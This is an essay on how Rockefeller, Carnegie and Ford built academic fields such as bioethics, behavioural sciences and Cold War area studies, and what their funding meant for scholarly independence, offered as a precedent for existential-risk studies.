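# Foundation-built academic fields as precedents for existential-risk studies

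## How foundations build academic fields, and what independence from them means

A foundation is a private body that gives away the income or capital of a fortune through grants. In the twentieth century a few American foundations, chiefly Rockefeller, Carnegie and Ford, used grants to create or greatly enlarge academic fields. Area studies (the study of a world region's languages, history, politics and culture together), demography (the statistical study of human populations), international agricultural research and arms control all owe much of their early growth to foundation grants, as does the more recent field of biosecurity. The funders usually had a practical aim. Whether the scholars they paid could later drop that aim, or publish against it, varied a good deal between fields.

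Existential-risk studies is a much younger field, concerned with events that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. A few donors largely built it, so it makes sense to look to the older cases for what may become of it.

### Why a founder would want a field

American law leaves foundations unusually free. According to Hammack and Anheier's *American Foundations*, a foundation must pay out a minimum each year for charitable purposes, which include education and science, and it may not enrich its donors or staff, back candidates or lobby directly for particular laws. It doesn't answer to voters or shareholders, and in almost every state its board can move money from one activity to another at any time. This last freedom is the main worry for scholars, because it lets a board stop funding a field whenever it chooses.

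Foundations have a lot of money in absolute terms. *Foundations in the United States* reports more than 76,600 grantmaking foundations in 2011, with $646 billion in assets. But these sums are small compared with what governments, universities and hospitals spend in the same areas, so a foundation that wants to change anything big has to find uses for its money where it will have more effect than the amount suggests.

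Bulmer's *Some observations on the history of large philanthropic foundations* traces the idea of funding knowledge to the years around 1900, when rich industrialists began to lose patience with ordinary charity. Joseph Rowntree, setting up his British trusts in 1904, complained that most giving addressed the surface of a problem rather than its causes. Frederick Gates, who managed John D. Rockefeller's giving, switched from individuals to institutions, partly because the fortune had grown too large to give away in small amounts.

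An academic field has people who treat a set of questions as their own, train students in them, publish in the same journals, compete for the same jobs and judge one another's work. Medical ethics in the United States was a subject long before it was a field in this sense. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) quotes a history of bioethics reporting that none of the 94 medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics, but that by 1984, after bioethics had emerged, 84 percent of schools did.

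A foundation that builds a field, instead of commissioning a single study to answer one question, gets a continuing supply of trained people who can answer later questions, including ones it never thought of. Their findings also carry the authority of a profession. In exchange, the foundation gives up some control, because researchers who can judge one another's work can also decide that the foundation was wrong.

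### The tools, roughly in order of use

Rockefeller created the Laura Spelman Rockefeller Memorial in 1918 in memory of his wife, and within a decade it had used nearly all the standard tools. Its director from 1922 was Beardsley Ruml, a 27-year-old psychologist who thought that social welfare work needed better social science before more money.

Ruml's staff began with a survey of American graduate programmes. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Lawrence Frank carried it out in 1923 and found little teaching of research methods, very few dissertations with empirical work, no research fellowships and few places to publish. These gaps were close to a list of things to fund. The political scientist Charles Merriam and others formed the Social Science Research Council in the same year, and its committees, each organised around a problem, helped the Memorial find promising topics and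 people. Such committees are inexpensive, and they help a funder who knows little about a subject learn whom to support.

Fellowships come next because a new field is short of people. Between 1924 and 1928, the Memorial paid for fellows in every social science, including 165 from outside the United States. Fellowships can also draw people from a neighbouring discipline. The Olin Fellows programme paid economics students to take law degrees, and Muehlhauser reports that 16 of its 33 fellows ended up in academic posts, mostly in law schools.

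Centres give these people somewhere to work together. The University of Chicago alone received $3.4 million from the Memorial, including $1.1 million for a social science building. In bioethics, the Hastings Center opened in 1969 with Rockefeller money as one of its main sources of funding. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which the Kennedy Foundation funded in 1971, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. A centre can start quickly because its founders don't have to persuade an existing department to change, but it also tends to depend on outside money for longer than a department does.

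Journals and associations usually follow. The Hastings Center started the *Hastings Center Report*, which soon became the field's leading journal, and the Russell Sage Foundation helped start the Society for Health and Human Values. Such journals and associations let scholars build a reputation among their peers as well as with a programme officer.

Permanent posts matter more for independence than anything earlier in the sequence, since they can move a salary off the grant and onto the university's payroll. The Memorial endowed some chairs and helped the London School of Economics hire full-time faculty. It also added to the school's endowment, which is capital a university invests so that the yearly income permanently supports a post or centre. If the fund pays out 4 percent a year, a post costing $200,000 a year needs an endowment of $5 million, which could otherwise fund many workshops.

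Core funding, which a centre may spend as it chooses, is second only to an endowment in usefulness. Bulmer notes that the big foundations gave leading private universities a good deal of core funding until the mid-1930s, then shifted towards grants for specific programmes and projects.

### Do the tools work?

Muehlhauser did his research for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is the main funder of existential-risk work. He chose cases partly because they resembled research on the risks of advanced AI as it stood in mid-2016, when that field was very young. His main finding is that funders have already tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and centres, and that these often work.

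Bioethics is his most careful case. He estimates that $10–20 million in funding from the late 1960s through the 1970s probably played a major part in remaking medical ethics, helped by the luck that doctors' organisations had almost entirely neglected the subject. American geriatrics took far more money. By 2012, the John A. Hartford Foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million for training, research, new centres and adding geriatric questions to licensing exams. Law and economics, which applies economic analysis to legal rules, grew through the persistence of one organiser, Henry Manne, and later through the John M. Olin Foundation, which paid for centres at elite law schools until other schools felt they had to keep up.

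Two of Muehlhauser's cases, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of later revival) and molecular nanotechnology (building objects atom by atom with tiny machines), continued for decades, largely on philanthropic money, without winning much scientific attention. Their advocates sought public attention before they had done much technical work and were rude about the neighbouring sciences. Cryobiologists and chemists then worked to keep them out. According to a cryonicist's account, which Muehlhauser warns may be biased, cryobiologists passed over colleagues with cryonics ties for promotion in their professional societies and blocked cryonicists from joining. He also allows that both fields may have stalled simply because their central claims were doubtful.

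The study is good evidence that the tools can work but weak evidence of how often they do, because Muehlhauser looked for cases with accessible histories, and historians seldom write about fields that fail early. He calls his write-ups impressionistic, except the one on bioethics, and says he does not know how fast the fields would have grown without the money. The study is also about growth rather than independence, and a field can grow very well while still doing whatever its patron likes.

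### Steering or following

Historians and sociologists have argued about foundations' influence on scholarship for more than forty years. In the introduction to *Philanthropy and Cultural Imperialism*, Arnove (1980) accused the Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations of "a corrosive influence" on democracy, because they concentrated wealth and power, answered to almost nobody and could "buy talent". Donald Fisher, who studied Rockefeller's social science funding, saw it as a way for a ruling class to keep its ideas dominant. In *The "Big 3" Foundations and American Global Power*, Parmar argues that the same three foundations helped to build American hegemony, largely through culture and ideas. A funder could have such influence without dictating results. In a review for The Wire, an Indian news site, Parmar cites the political theorist Harold Laski's remark that once a rich foundation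 offers money for a subject, plenty of academics discover a lifelong interest in it.

Bulmer thinks the ruling-class thesis is unproven. The people involved do not fit it well. Andrew Carnegie campaigned in Britain to abolish the monarchy and the House of Lords, and Ruml was the grandson of a Czech labourer. Some of the grants do not fit well either. The Carnegie Corporation, a rather conformist body, paid for Gunnar Myrdal's *An American Dilemma* (1944), which Bulmer calls the greatest liberal critique of the position of black Americans in its half-century. According to Turner's summary in *Bulmer and the Historical Sensibility* (2022), Bulmer thinks the Memorial's aims were mainly scientific. Karl and Katz (1981), in *The American Private Philanthropic Foundation and the public sphere 1890–1930*, had already described the standing complaints against foundations as largely populist, with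 the same themes recurring.

The biographical argument seems weak, since a labourer's grandson can steer a discipline as well as anyone. Myrdal is a better counterexample, but he is only one example. Resolving the dispute required a case where the archives show who acted first, and Emily Hauptmann's work on the behavioural sciences comes closest to providing one.

Behaviouralists in political science studied parties, interest groups and public opinion, often with surveys and statistics, instead of the history of laws and formal institutions. The Ford Foundation spent about $24 million on the behavioural sciences between 1951 and 1957. On the surface, Ford seems to have followed scholars, because some political scientists had studied political behaviour since the 1920s, and Ford's officers thought political science backward and gave most of the foundation's money to psychologists and sociologists.

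*The Constitution of Behavioralism* (Hauptmann, 2009) uses records that cast doubt on the idea that Ford was meeting pent-up demand. Ford's first large grants were unsolicited, and the University of California, Berkeley, which received $300,000 in 1950, took eight years to start spending it. Ford also helped choose the name "behavioral sciences". Donald Marquis, a psychologist who helped plan the programme, wanted to avoid "social science" because people linked it with social reform and socialism, which gives the critics some support.

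Foundation money also affected hiring. Marquis recalled using his Ford grant to save the job of Samuel Eldersveld, a young behaviouralist whose department at the University of Michigan was about to dismiss him. According to Rebecca Lowen, whose account Hauptmann follows, Stanford's provost, Frederick Terman, sought a prominent behaviouralist for a theorist's post after the department had recommended its own candidates. The department still hired the traditional theorist Mulford Sibley in 1958, but the university later denied him tenure. Terman thought Sibley unlikely to win outside grants, but Sibley was also a pacifist whose campaigning irritated the administration, so money cannot be the whole explanation.

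Carnegie pursued the same goal more quietly. In *Carnegie, Ford, and the Rapid Rise of Behavioral Approaches*, Hauptmann shows that its officers directed projects from start to finish, including a popular book on social science and a study of the 1952 presidential election, while presenting them as the work of the Social Science Research Council. Charles Dollard, then a Carnegie officer and later its president, afterwards called himself and his associates "propagandists for the behavioral sciences". According to a 2023 review of Hauptmann's book *Foundations and American Political Science*, she found overall that political scientists responded to the foundations' agenda more than the foundations responded to theirs.

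In this case, the critics are mostly right about which questions got studied and who got hired. Hauptmann's evidence comes from a handful of universities and does not show that Ford told anyone what to conclude. Parmar's stronger claim, that the rich do not fund independent studies of their own power, is harder to check because unfunded studies leave little record in the archives.

### Four kinds of independence

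Independence covers at least four separate properties, and a field can have some without the others. Much of the disagreement comes from treating them as one.

A field is financially independent if it could lose its largest funder and continue. The best evidence is that it has already done so. Ford closed its behavioural programme in 1957, and the behavioural sciences continued in departments and centres that had other income by then. Where no funder has left yet, the evidence has to come from budgets: how many salaries universities pay from their own funds, how large the endowments are, and how many months a centre could run if its largest grant stopped.

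Independence of agenda means that scholars, not funders, decide which questions to study. Letters and grant files can show who first proposed a topic, and the ratio of core to restricted funding roughly indicates how much choice a centre has. One example is the Center for the Advanced Study of the Behavioral Sciences in California, which Ford spent $10.35 million to create and endow. Bernard Berelson, who ran the programme, hoped the Center would lead new developments, but he was disappointed when it became a kind of retreat where visiting scholars did their own work.

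A field has independence of conclusions if its scholars can publish findings that go against the founding aim and still keep their funding and posts. To assess this, one needs to know who dissented, where they published, and what happened to their next grant or contract. A lack of dissenters does not show whether a field is independent, because everyone may honestly agree, the funder may have picked people who already agreed, or the doubters may be keeping quiet.

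Career independence means that hiring and promotion do not depend on the founding funder or its close associates. Eldersveld's rescue shows how easily this independence can be lost. Evidence would include who sits on appointment committees, who pays for junior posts, and whether someone who has never taken the founder's money can get a permanent job in the field.

### Measuring concentration

Only the financial kind lends itself to a simple number. Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each firm's share and adding the squares, and the same sum works for funders:

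H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where each s is one funder's share of the field's income. A single funder gives 1, and n equal funders give 1/n. Suppose three funders supply 80, 10 and 10 percent. Then H = 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. With shares of 40, 30 and 30 percent, H = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.34, close to the minimum for three funders. Squaring makes the largest share dominate, which suits the purpose, since the largest funder's exit would hurt most.

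A low H is reassuring only if the funders would act independently. If the two 30 percent funders draw on the same fortune, a fall in one share price hits both, so they should be counted as a single 60 percent funder, which raises H to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If all three rely on that fortune, H is 1. Shared beliefs can have a similar effect on a field's agenda and conclusions, because if one funder turns a scholar down for unwelcome views, the next probably will too. For example, Carnegie and Ford would count as two funders in this calculation, but they were closer to one for a political theorist in 1952 who had no interest in surveys.

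The average can also mislead, because a field with three centres, each funded entirely by a different foundation, looks diverse even though any of the centres could close if its funder withdrew. It helps more if a second funder can take over the same work for its own reasons. When Carnegie stopped paying for Michigan's election studies, Rockefeller, which had broader interests and was also funding political theory, provided the grants that kept them going.

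## How Rockefeller, Carnegie and Ford built area studies

Area studies had the same three patrons as the behavioural sciences but much less to build on. According to Chen (2020), *To Make World Culture Our Own*, an undergraduate thesis based largely on foundation archives, American universities had produced fewer than sixty PhDs on the non-Western world by 1940, and most of those scholars worked on antiquity. The foundations had no stock of specialists to organise, so they had to start with people who could read the languages.

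### Languages and the war

Rockefeller was already funding language training in the 1930s, when hardly any Americans studied Chinese or Japanese. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), a federation of scholarly associations in the humanities, led the training, first at the Library of Congress and then at summer institutes at Harvard, Columbia, Berkeley and Cornell. The institutes soon added Russian, and by 1939 Turkish and Arabic. On the eve of war, a dozen institutions were teaching at least one of these languages with Rockefeller money. Their teachers had developed short, intensive courses, which the army needed when it had to train speakers of Burmese and Persian quickly.

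The Army Specialized Training Program, which began in 1942, ran on 227 campuses. Chen counts 55 language programmes and 13 on the "civil affairs" of foreign regions, with enrolment in language courses peaking at 13,185 in December 1943. Columbia also trained naval officers to administer territory that the Allies might occupy. Each officer specialised in one area and learned its geography, history, institutions and language. No single department could teach all this, so Columbia took teachers from across the social sciences.

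The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime intelligence agency, also organised its research by region. Geroid Robinson, a Columbia historian, ran its Soviet division and expanded it from three scholars to sixty, drawn from several disciplines. By the middle of the war, area studies existed in practice, but it was unclear whether it would survive demobilisation.

Philip Mosely, who taught Russian history at Cornell, had raised this with Rockefeller in 1941. Emergency courses would meet the immediate need, he wrote, but someone also had to plan for the "long-run problem" of keeping Slavic studies alive in universities. In March 1943, Rockefeller hosted a conference where professors met officials from the State Department, the OSS and other agencies. At the conference, Mosely worried about the younger men who had become useful in war work and had no university post to return to. A broader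 conference followed in 1944, with officers from Carnegie and veterans of the military programmes.

### Columbia and Harvard

Schuyler Wallace, who directed the naval school at Columbia, wrote to Rockefeller in February 1945 asking for money to set up a school of international affairs with several regional institutes. He put Russia first because of "the urgency of the country's need". The Soviet Union was still an American ally, which is evidence against the view that the Cold War created the field.

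The Russian Institute opened in September 1946 with $500,000 from Rockefeller, and Carnegie added $100,000 between 1947 and 1951. Robinson became director and hired four colleagues to cover international relations, economics, law and literature. Mosely came from the State Department, and the economist Abram Bergson had served on the American delegation at Potsdam. The program took two years, half of it in the institute and half in the new School of International Affairs. Within the institute, students took two courses in their own discipline and four in others, so an economist would also learn some Soviet law and literature.

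The institute served the government from the start. The army and air force sent officers to study there, and graduates went to military intelligence and the State Department. The foundations kept files on what the students researched and where they found work, noting in particular how many joined the Foreign Service. Chen adds that the foundations often had a direct say in appointing professors and visitors whose salaries they paid. Chen cites a memorandum on Ford's visiting scholars, so the claim is better supported for visitors than for permanent staff.

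Carnegie led the funding at Harvard. *Boundary Displacement* (Cumings, 1997) puts Carnegie's first grant to the Russian Research Center at $740,000 in 1947, and the centre opened the following year. The Harvard Crimson's *Carnegie Funds Go To Russian Center* (1951) reported a second grant of $750,000 to fund five more years after the first ran out. Carnegie's two grants came to nearly $1.5 million over about a decade, though the centre also took a large research contract from the US Air Force.

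Rockefeller spread its money more widely. It spent over $8 million on area studies between 1946 and 1954, including Slavic studies at Stanford, Far Eastern studies at the University of Washington and programmes in Mexico, the Netherlands and Sweden. Rockefeller and Carnegie also jointly funded a Near Eastern programme at Princeton, which opened in 1947.

### What the funders wanted

Charles Fahs, a Rockefeller humanities officer, described the aims in 1954 as "cultural enrichment" and a stronger national capacity for "sound foreign policy". The second aim was much easier to explain to trustees and government officials. John Gardner of Carnegie wrote to the State Department in 1947 that the two organisations seemed to be in "fundamental agreement" about area programmes. Carnegie also invited State Department officials to its conferences for professors to offer a non-academic view.

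Foundation officers also hoped to reform the universities. Chester Barnard, Rockefeller's president, thought the orthodox disciplines "pretty defective bases for the analysis of concrete situations". A regional centre would make economists, anthropologists and historians work on the same problem. The idea also appealed within Rockefeller because the foundation's humanities and social science divisions had been trying to work together since 1928 without much success. Gardner wanted to go faster and proposed "reconversion fellowships", which would turn people who had already proved themselves in a discipline into area experts.

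Joseph Willits, who headed Rockefeller's social science division, was more concerned about quality than some of his colleagues. He feared that teaching without research would decline into "travelogue reporting", so he insisted on research. This gave the centres a scholarly purpose beyond training officials and, in the long run, made them harder to direct.

Public understanding ranked third among the foundations' aims. They funded undergraduate programmes, including some at small colleges, and their officers often spoke of educating citizens for a smaller world. But a 1944 planning memorandum in Rockefeller's files conceded only that undergraduates might gain from some insight into Chinese, Muslim or Russian culture, and warned that too much could produce "culturally dispossessed and generally maladjusted human beings".

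### Ford's money

Ford joined in the early 1950s and soon outspent Rockefeller and Carnegie. It first funded individuals, through area fellowships that Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of American donors, puts at $35 million over two and a half decades. The fellowships paid for what a normal doctoral programme couldn't, such as years abroad learning a difficult language. As the fellows began to fill the new fields, Ford funded institutions too, with $15 million in grants from 1960 and another $21 million in 1961 for programmes at Indiana, Northwestern, Michigan, Yale, Princeton and elsewhere.

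Cumings gives a far larger figure of $270 million to 34 universities for area and language studies from 1953 to 1966. Chen gives about the same sum for multidisciplinary research and training on world regions from 1956 to 1966. They are almost certainly reporting the same total from different books, with at least one starting date wrong.

The Philanthropy Roundtable's three sums total just $71 million, and Ford must have paid some of the fellowship money after 1966. But these sums are only examples of Ford's giving. Cumings also mentions that Ford decided in the late 1950s to put at least $30 million into Chinese studies alone, though some of this may overlap with the grants of 1960 and 1961. The gap most likely arises because the $270 million covers everything Ford gave universities under a broad international heading, while its grants specifically for building area centres came to much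 less.

If the $270 million figure is right, Ford gave the 34 universities an average of nearly $8 million each, about as much as Rockefeller spent on the whole field in nine years. No other foundation could easily have replaced Ford's funding.

### The regional committees

The foundations relied on the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), which had received $6.6 million from Rockefeller between 1924 and 1947, to help choose projects. The SSRC, often jointly with the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), appointed a committee of senior scholars for each region. These committees awarded grants and fellowships, coordinated the centres and were supposed to decide what the field should study next. The foundations funded and monitored the committees.

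Much of the work was dull but useful. David Engerman, a historian of Soviet studies, describes it in *The Cold War's Organization Man* (2009), his profile of Mosely for the magazine *Humanities*. Mosely was the first chair of the Joint Committee on Slavic Studies. In 1953 the committee was working out which American libraries should hold which Soviet newspapers and how to protect the papers from overeager postal inspectors. In 1956 it was organising microfilm and sending a young historian to Moscow to arrange book purchases. It also backed a journal of translated Soviet newspaper articles, the *Current Digest of the Soviet Press*. Sales never covered the journal's costs, so it relied on money from the CIA, which was officially secret but widely known.

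The Middle East committee, which the SSRC set up in 1951, had a harder time. According to Lockman's *Field Notes* (2016), a history of Middle East studies drawn from foundation and university archives, it failed both to produce a research programme and to win money from Ford. A reconstituted committee did better from the mid-1950s, when funds were plentiful, and built up language courses, fellowships and library resources. It never found the distinctive theory its members thought a real field should have. Many of them believed they were falling behind political science, although Lockman points out that much of political scientists' work at the time led nowhere.

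These committees gave scholars some control over the agenda, and scholars disagreed about how to use it. The ACLS wanted Middle East studies to concentrate on languages and undergraduate teaching, while the SSRC preferred social science and graduate training. The SSRC prevailed. Academics were on both sides, so the result is hard to attribute to the funders alone. But Chen quotes a recollection that the foundations, working through the SSRC, were "twisting arms very, very vigorously" to interest scholars in modernisation theory, which held that traditional societies pass through stages as they become modern.

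A more serious weakness was that so few people made the decisions. Mosely succeeded Robinson as director of Columbia's institute in 1951, chaired the Slavic committee and advised Ford. He also sat on the board of the East European Fund, which passed Ford money to a research programme for Soviet émigrés that he had set up at Columbia. Engerman describes the network that ran Soviet studies as self-selected and full of Columbia and Harvard men. The field had several funders, but if Mosely disliked a young Russianist, he or one of his friends would probably have had a say in the decision at each of them.

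### How far the security state made the field

In a 1964 lecture at Johns Hopkins, McGeorge Bundy, then national security adviser, said that the first great centre of area studies had been the OSS rather than any university. He hoped that area programmes and the intelligence agencies would always remain closely connected. The lecture became the favourite text of the field's critics. Bundy became president of the Ford Foundation in 1966.

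Cumings, a historian of Korea, thinks Bundy was essentially right about the facts. He argues that political and economic power determined which places Americans studied and how, and that the foundations worked alongside the intelligence agencies in shaping this research. He denies alleging a conspiracy and bases his case on letters and memoranda. He also draws on the historian Sigmund Diamond, who used heavily censored government files to show that Harvard's Russian Research Center worked with both the CIA and the FBI. By 1949 the FBI was receiving the centre's results through Harvard's president, James Conant. At Columbia, a CIA officer asked Mosely in 1955 to schedule recruitment interviews with students, as he had the year before, and Mosely agreed.

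Ford's planning also involved the CIA. In May 1953, a consultant working on a set of proposed country studies listed a conversation with Allen Dulles, the agency's director, as the first step. He also asked whether Ford should give the CIA the names of scholars it was considering. Another memorandum described the purpose more mildly, as keeping interested agencies informed. That October, Dulles and several CIA officials attended a Ford conference on Soviet and Slavic fellowships, where participants suggested refusing awards to supporters of parties "inimical to the best interests of the United States". Of this evidence, that suggestion raises the most serious concern about academic independence, because a political test for fellowships removes dissenters before they have written anything. Cumings does not show how often Ford applied such a test.

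Cumings's evidence from a proposed institute of Slavic studies is weaker than it looks. He treats the institute as a model for later centres, and a Rockefeller official wrote in 1948 that "the most compelling aspect" of it was its intelligence function. But Columbia's institute was already two years old by then, and Engerman calls the 1948 scheme, which was meant to resettle émigré scholars in Washington, a failure.

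Lockman accepts that the Office of Strategic Services mattered but still finds it "simplistic" to call area studies a product or servant of the national security state. The American Council of Learned Societies had been bringing together scholars of the non-Western world since the late 1920s, long before that state existed. He shows that foundations paid for Middle East studies until federal money arrived in 1958, and he doubts that the field's scholars had much effect on policy.

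The point about who paid is correct, but private money could come with much the same priorities as public money, since Gardner had been an OSS officer and Fahs had run the OSS's Far Eastern division. Lockman's interwar evidence is stronger, because it shows that some scholars and funders wanted this kind of work for their own reasons. The disagreement also arises partly because the evidence comes from different regional fields. Cumings's best documents concern the Russian centres, where the government's interest was greatest, while Lockman worked mainly on a field whose committee couldn't get funding from Ford for years.

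Soviet studies is therefore the harder test, and Engerman's findings there differ from what Cumings's documents would suggest. He traces the field more to the Second World War than to the Cold War. In *The ironies of the Iron Curtain*, he describes a surprising range of political views among its members, some of whom had past or present ties to radical parties. He also describes rapid growth in Slavic literature and other humanities that were of little use to military planners.

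Engerman's best example is the Refugee Interview Project, which Harvard's centre ran for the Air Force in the early 1950s. He told Inside Higher Ed that he had expected it to be about choosing targets. Some Air Force officers did want that, but the officers in charge wanted good sociology. The researchers concluded that the Soviet Union was a stable industrial society whose citizens broadly supported their government and were proud of its power. If anything, the researchers understated the repression. Their conclusion was unwelcome to the many people in Washington, including some in the Air Force, who wanted to push Soviet power out of Eastern Europe.

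So a scholar at the Harvard centre could tell a military sponsor something that hawks did not want to hear, partly because the sponsor was divided and the researchers had friends on the sympathetic side. Cumings's claims about who got into the field and which regions received money first are better supported.

Scholars who worked closely with the government could still come under suspicion. Cumings suggests, admitting some exaggeration, that a scholar of an enemy country either consulted for the government or risked an FBI investigation. Mosely consulted for the government and held top secret clearances at nine agencies, but in January 1954 he learned that it had revoked them, mainly because he had once belonged to the Institute of Pacific Relations, a research organisation that Senator Joseph McCarthy had attacked. He needed six months and some fifty affidavits, a dozen of them from ambassadors,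 to get the clearances back.

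## How area studies turned on its founders' aims and lost its funders

The foundations and the government had wanted experts on foreign regions who could help with American policy. By the mid-1960s they had many, and a good number of them thought the policy in Vietnam was wrong.

George Kahin, a political scientist at Cornell who specialised in Southeast Asia, was an early critic of the Vietnam War. The Rockefeller Archive Center lists Cornell's programme on the region among those that Rockefeller helped to fund. In 1965 Kahin was a featured speaker at the first national teach-in on the war, a public debate in Washington. McGeorge Bundy, who had praised the close ties between area programmes and intelligence agencies a year earlier, was due to defend the war there but withdrew at the last moment.

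These specialists had spent years learning a language and living in the region, often with foundation funding, so they could compare what officials claimed with what local people wrote and said. Many also had university posts, which officials could not take away. But the same training produced few sympathisers with Moscow. Cumings observes that the Soviet Union never attracted much sympathy from postwar American academics, whereas China did, both before and after its revolution. The training equipped specialists for informed dissent when the war in Asia gave them a reason for it.

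### The Committee of Concerned Asian Scholars

Most of the organised opposition came from graduate students and young professors. In 1968 about 500 scholars formed a caucus against the war at the annual meeting of the Association for Asian Studies, the field's professional body. Within a year the caucus had become the Committee of Concerned Asian Scholars, with several hundred members and chapters at all the major American centres of Asian studies, according to Hodes in *CCAS*, a 1969 report for Harvard's student newspaper.

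Members accused their profession of complicity in the Vietnam War, or at best of silence about it. In their March 1969 statement of purpose, reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Committee of Concerned Asian Scholars*, they held specialists responsible for the consequences of their research and complained that the structure of the profession "has often perverted scholarship". The association's conference programme, for example, had nothing on the war or Communist China.

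The two sides met in Boston that same month. About thirty people from the committee's own conference walked into a panel sponsored by the government's Agency for International Development, where Samuel Huntington of Harvard had a paper on political succession in Southeast Asia. I. Milton Sachs, a political scientist at Brandeis, moved to eject them because he "refused to argue with barbarians". The panel discussed the motion for half an hour and shelved it. Sachs then resigned from the group and walked out.

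The committee's members opposed modernisation theory, which the foundations had promoted through the Social Science Research Council (SSRC). Under that theory, every healthy country ends up looking like the United States, so Maoist China could only be a case of something gone wrong. Members wanted to study China by its own logic. De Giorgi (2017), in *Global Maoism and the Long 1960s as a Turning Point*, a review of Fabio Lanza's history of the committee, adds that they attacked the older scholars' claim to be politically neutral. Those scholars had reasons for caution, having seen what McCarthyism did to colleagues in the early 1950s.

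In autumn 1969 the committee's Columbia chapter began investigating who had funded and run Chinese studies over the previous decade. The Association for Asian Studies responded by inviting the chapter to join its presidential panel in 1971. The committee's journal, the *Bulletin of Concerned Asian Scholars*, printed the chapter's report that year with a comment by John Fairbank of Harvard, the most influential China historian in the country. According to Martha Winnacker, who joined the committee as a Berkeley graduate student in 1968, the 1971 special issue argued that government priorities had shaped the China field both through federal grants and through supposedly independent bodies such as Ford and the SSRC.

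Between 1972 and 1974 the committee tried to organise a boycott of these funders. Winnacker says it proved impractical because there were no other funders to apply to. It also split the members, especially in 1973, when the organisers of a study trip to China required participants to support the boycott. China cancelled the trip. Scholars could attack Ford in print and before their whole profession, but they couldn't do without its money.

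The committee's influence is harder to judge. De Giorgi credits its members with reshaping their field and reports Lanza's view that they anticipated theoretical debates of the 1990s. Lanza sounded less sure in an interview for the University of Arizona's *New Book Revisits a Forgotten Moment in U.S.-China Relations* (2017), saying that Americans had never really moved away from judging China by modernisation theory. He also conceded that the members were sometimes wrong about Maoism, partly because they lacked information and partly because they were naive. In 1971 they sent the first American scholarly delegation to the People's Republic. The country's turn to market reforms later in the decade removed the alternative they had hoped to learn from, and the committee disbanded in 1979.

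Its mistakes about Mao matter less to the scholarship than one might expect, because most of the *Bulletin*'s articles were not about China. Winnacker counted only 28 about China among the 150 in the first seven volumes, and 40 among the 204 published from 1975 to 1983. The journal survives as *Critical Asian Studies*, and its editors still want work "at the intersection of scholarship and activism", according to its *Statement of Purpose*.

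Several of the committee's members became prominent scholars of contemporary China, according to De Giorgi, so open hostility to the field's patrons did not rule out a career in it. This is decent evidence that careers did not depend on the patrons' approval, though it comes from the people who stayed. Winnacker left graduate school in 1970 meaning to return, but took a job with a peace organisation and never became an academic. Nothing in her account suggests that anyone forced her out. Still, a history that follows the committee's successful members would miss anyone whom a university had quietly declined to hire.

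### Unintended by whom?

The sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein, who began as an Africa specialist, discussed this outcome in *The Unintended Consequences of Cold War Area Studies* (1997). In his account, the sponsors wanted usable knowledge of places that American universities had neglected. Economists, political scientists and sociologists had until then mostly studied the West and left the rest of the world to anthropologists and Orientalists. Area programmes had all these scholars study the same regions, which made the old division of labour hard to defend. Wallerstein thought this helped open the universities to subjects the sponsors had never considered, including ethnic studies and women's studies.

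The argument that area studies turned on its founders' aims is stronger for its politics than for its mixing of disciplines. Chester Barnard at Rockefeller and John Gardner at Carnegie both hoped that area centres would shake up the departments, so they funded that mixing deliberately. They did not plan for a generation of Asia specialists who would oppose the Vietnam War.

Some of the scholars who took the money planned for disagreement. According to a review of his biography in Taiwan Today, Fairbank raised funds for Chinese studies by appealing to the national interest, then protected his colleagues' freedom to do work that criticised prevailing views or was useless for policy. James Peck, a Harvard graduate student and one of the committee's organisers, tested this by accusing Fairbank himself, in the *Bulletin*, of using modernisation theory to justify American intervention. Fairbank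 argued back at length, in public and in private, and the reviewer thought he rather enjoyed it.

Fairbank's case is the best evidence here that a field's conclusions could be independent of its funders, but it also shows how much that independence could depend on the person in charge. He was the intermediary between the funders and the students, as Philip Mosely had been in Soviet studies, and he happened to be tolerant.

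### Other people's money

By the time the committee attacked Ford, the field already had another large funder, the federal government. In 1958 Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, whose Title VI paid for language and area centres and student fellowships. Congress later moved these programmes into the Higher Education Act. In *Title VI Today and the Future(s) of SEEES*, Magdó (2026) calls them the backbone of American capacity in international education. She has a stake in them, because she helps run a centre at the University of Pittsburgh that depended on them, but critics and defenders of the field agree about its reliance on federal money.

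Ford began to withdraw gradually in the late 1960s. In 1976 it offered Harvard's East Asian centre, which was trying to build an endowment, $600,000 if the centre could raise three times as much elsewhere, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Foundation Aids Projects Here*. It also made large grants to Asian studies at Columbia and Stanford. Fairbank said he had "no idea if we will make it". If the centre had met the condition and invested the whole $2.4 million, a 4 percent payout would have provided $96,000 a year, enough for a few salaries but far less than the funding of the early 1960s.

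A matching grant of this kind is a considerate way for a funder to leave, because it gives a centre time and a reason to find other supporters. Harvard was better placed than most to find them. For many centres the obvious replacement was federal funding under Title VI, which didn't depend on having rich alumni.

The end of the Cold War removed the reason most patrons had given for funding area studies. Cumings describes how the foundations cut their support for the field in the 1990s and turned to cross-regional themes such as "development and democracy". The SSRC and the American Council of Learned Societies feared for their survival and began their first big reorganisation in more than thirty years. In 1996 the SSRC abolished the regional committees. Later in the decade, Ford tried to revive the field with a grant programme called "Crossing Borders", which encouraged universities to connect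 the study of different regions.

Those committees had let a few senior insiders choose what deserved support, but the insiders were at least scholars of the region. When the committees ended, specialists on China or the Middle East lost the one national body where they could set priorities together and present them to a funder. Cumings concluded, in what he admitted were crude terms, that "power and money had found their subject first" and scholars had followed. He published this in the *Bulletin of Concerned Asian Scholars*, which had published the same complaint about Ford in 1971.

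His point holds for centres, fellowships and new projects. It is less true of an individual professor, who could go on writing about peasant religion in Java whatever the foundations preferred, because the university paid the salary. Scholars' freedom to choose what they study in area studies therefore depends a lot on their rank. A doctoral student who needs two years of Uzbek still has to find someone to fund the training.

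### The end of Title VI grants

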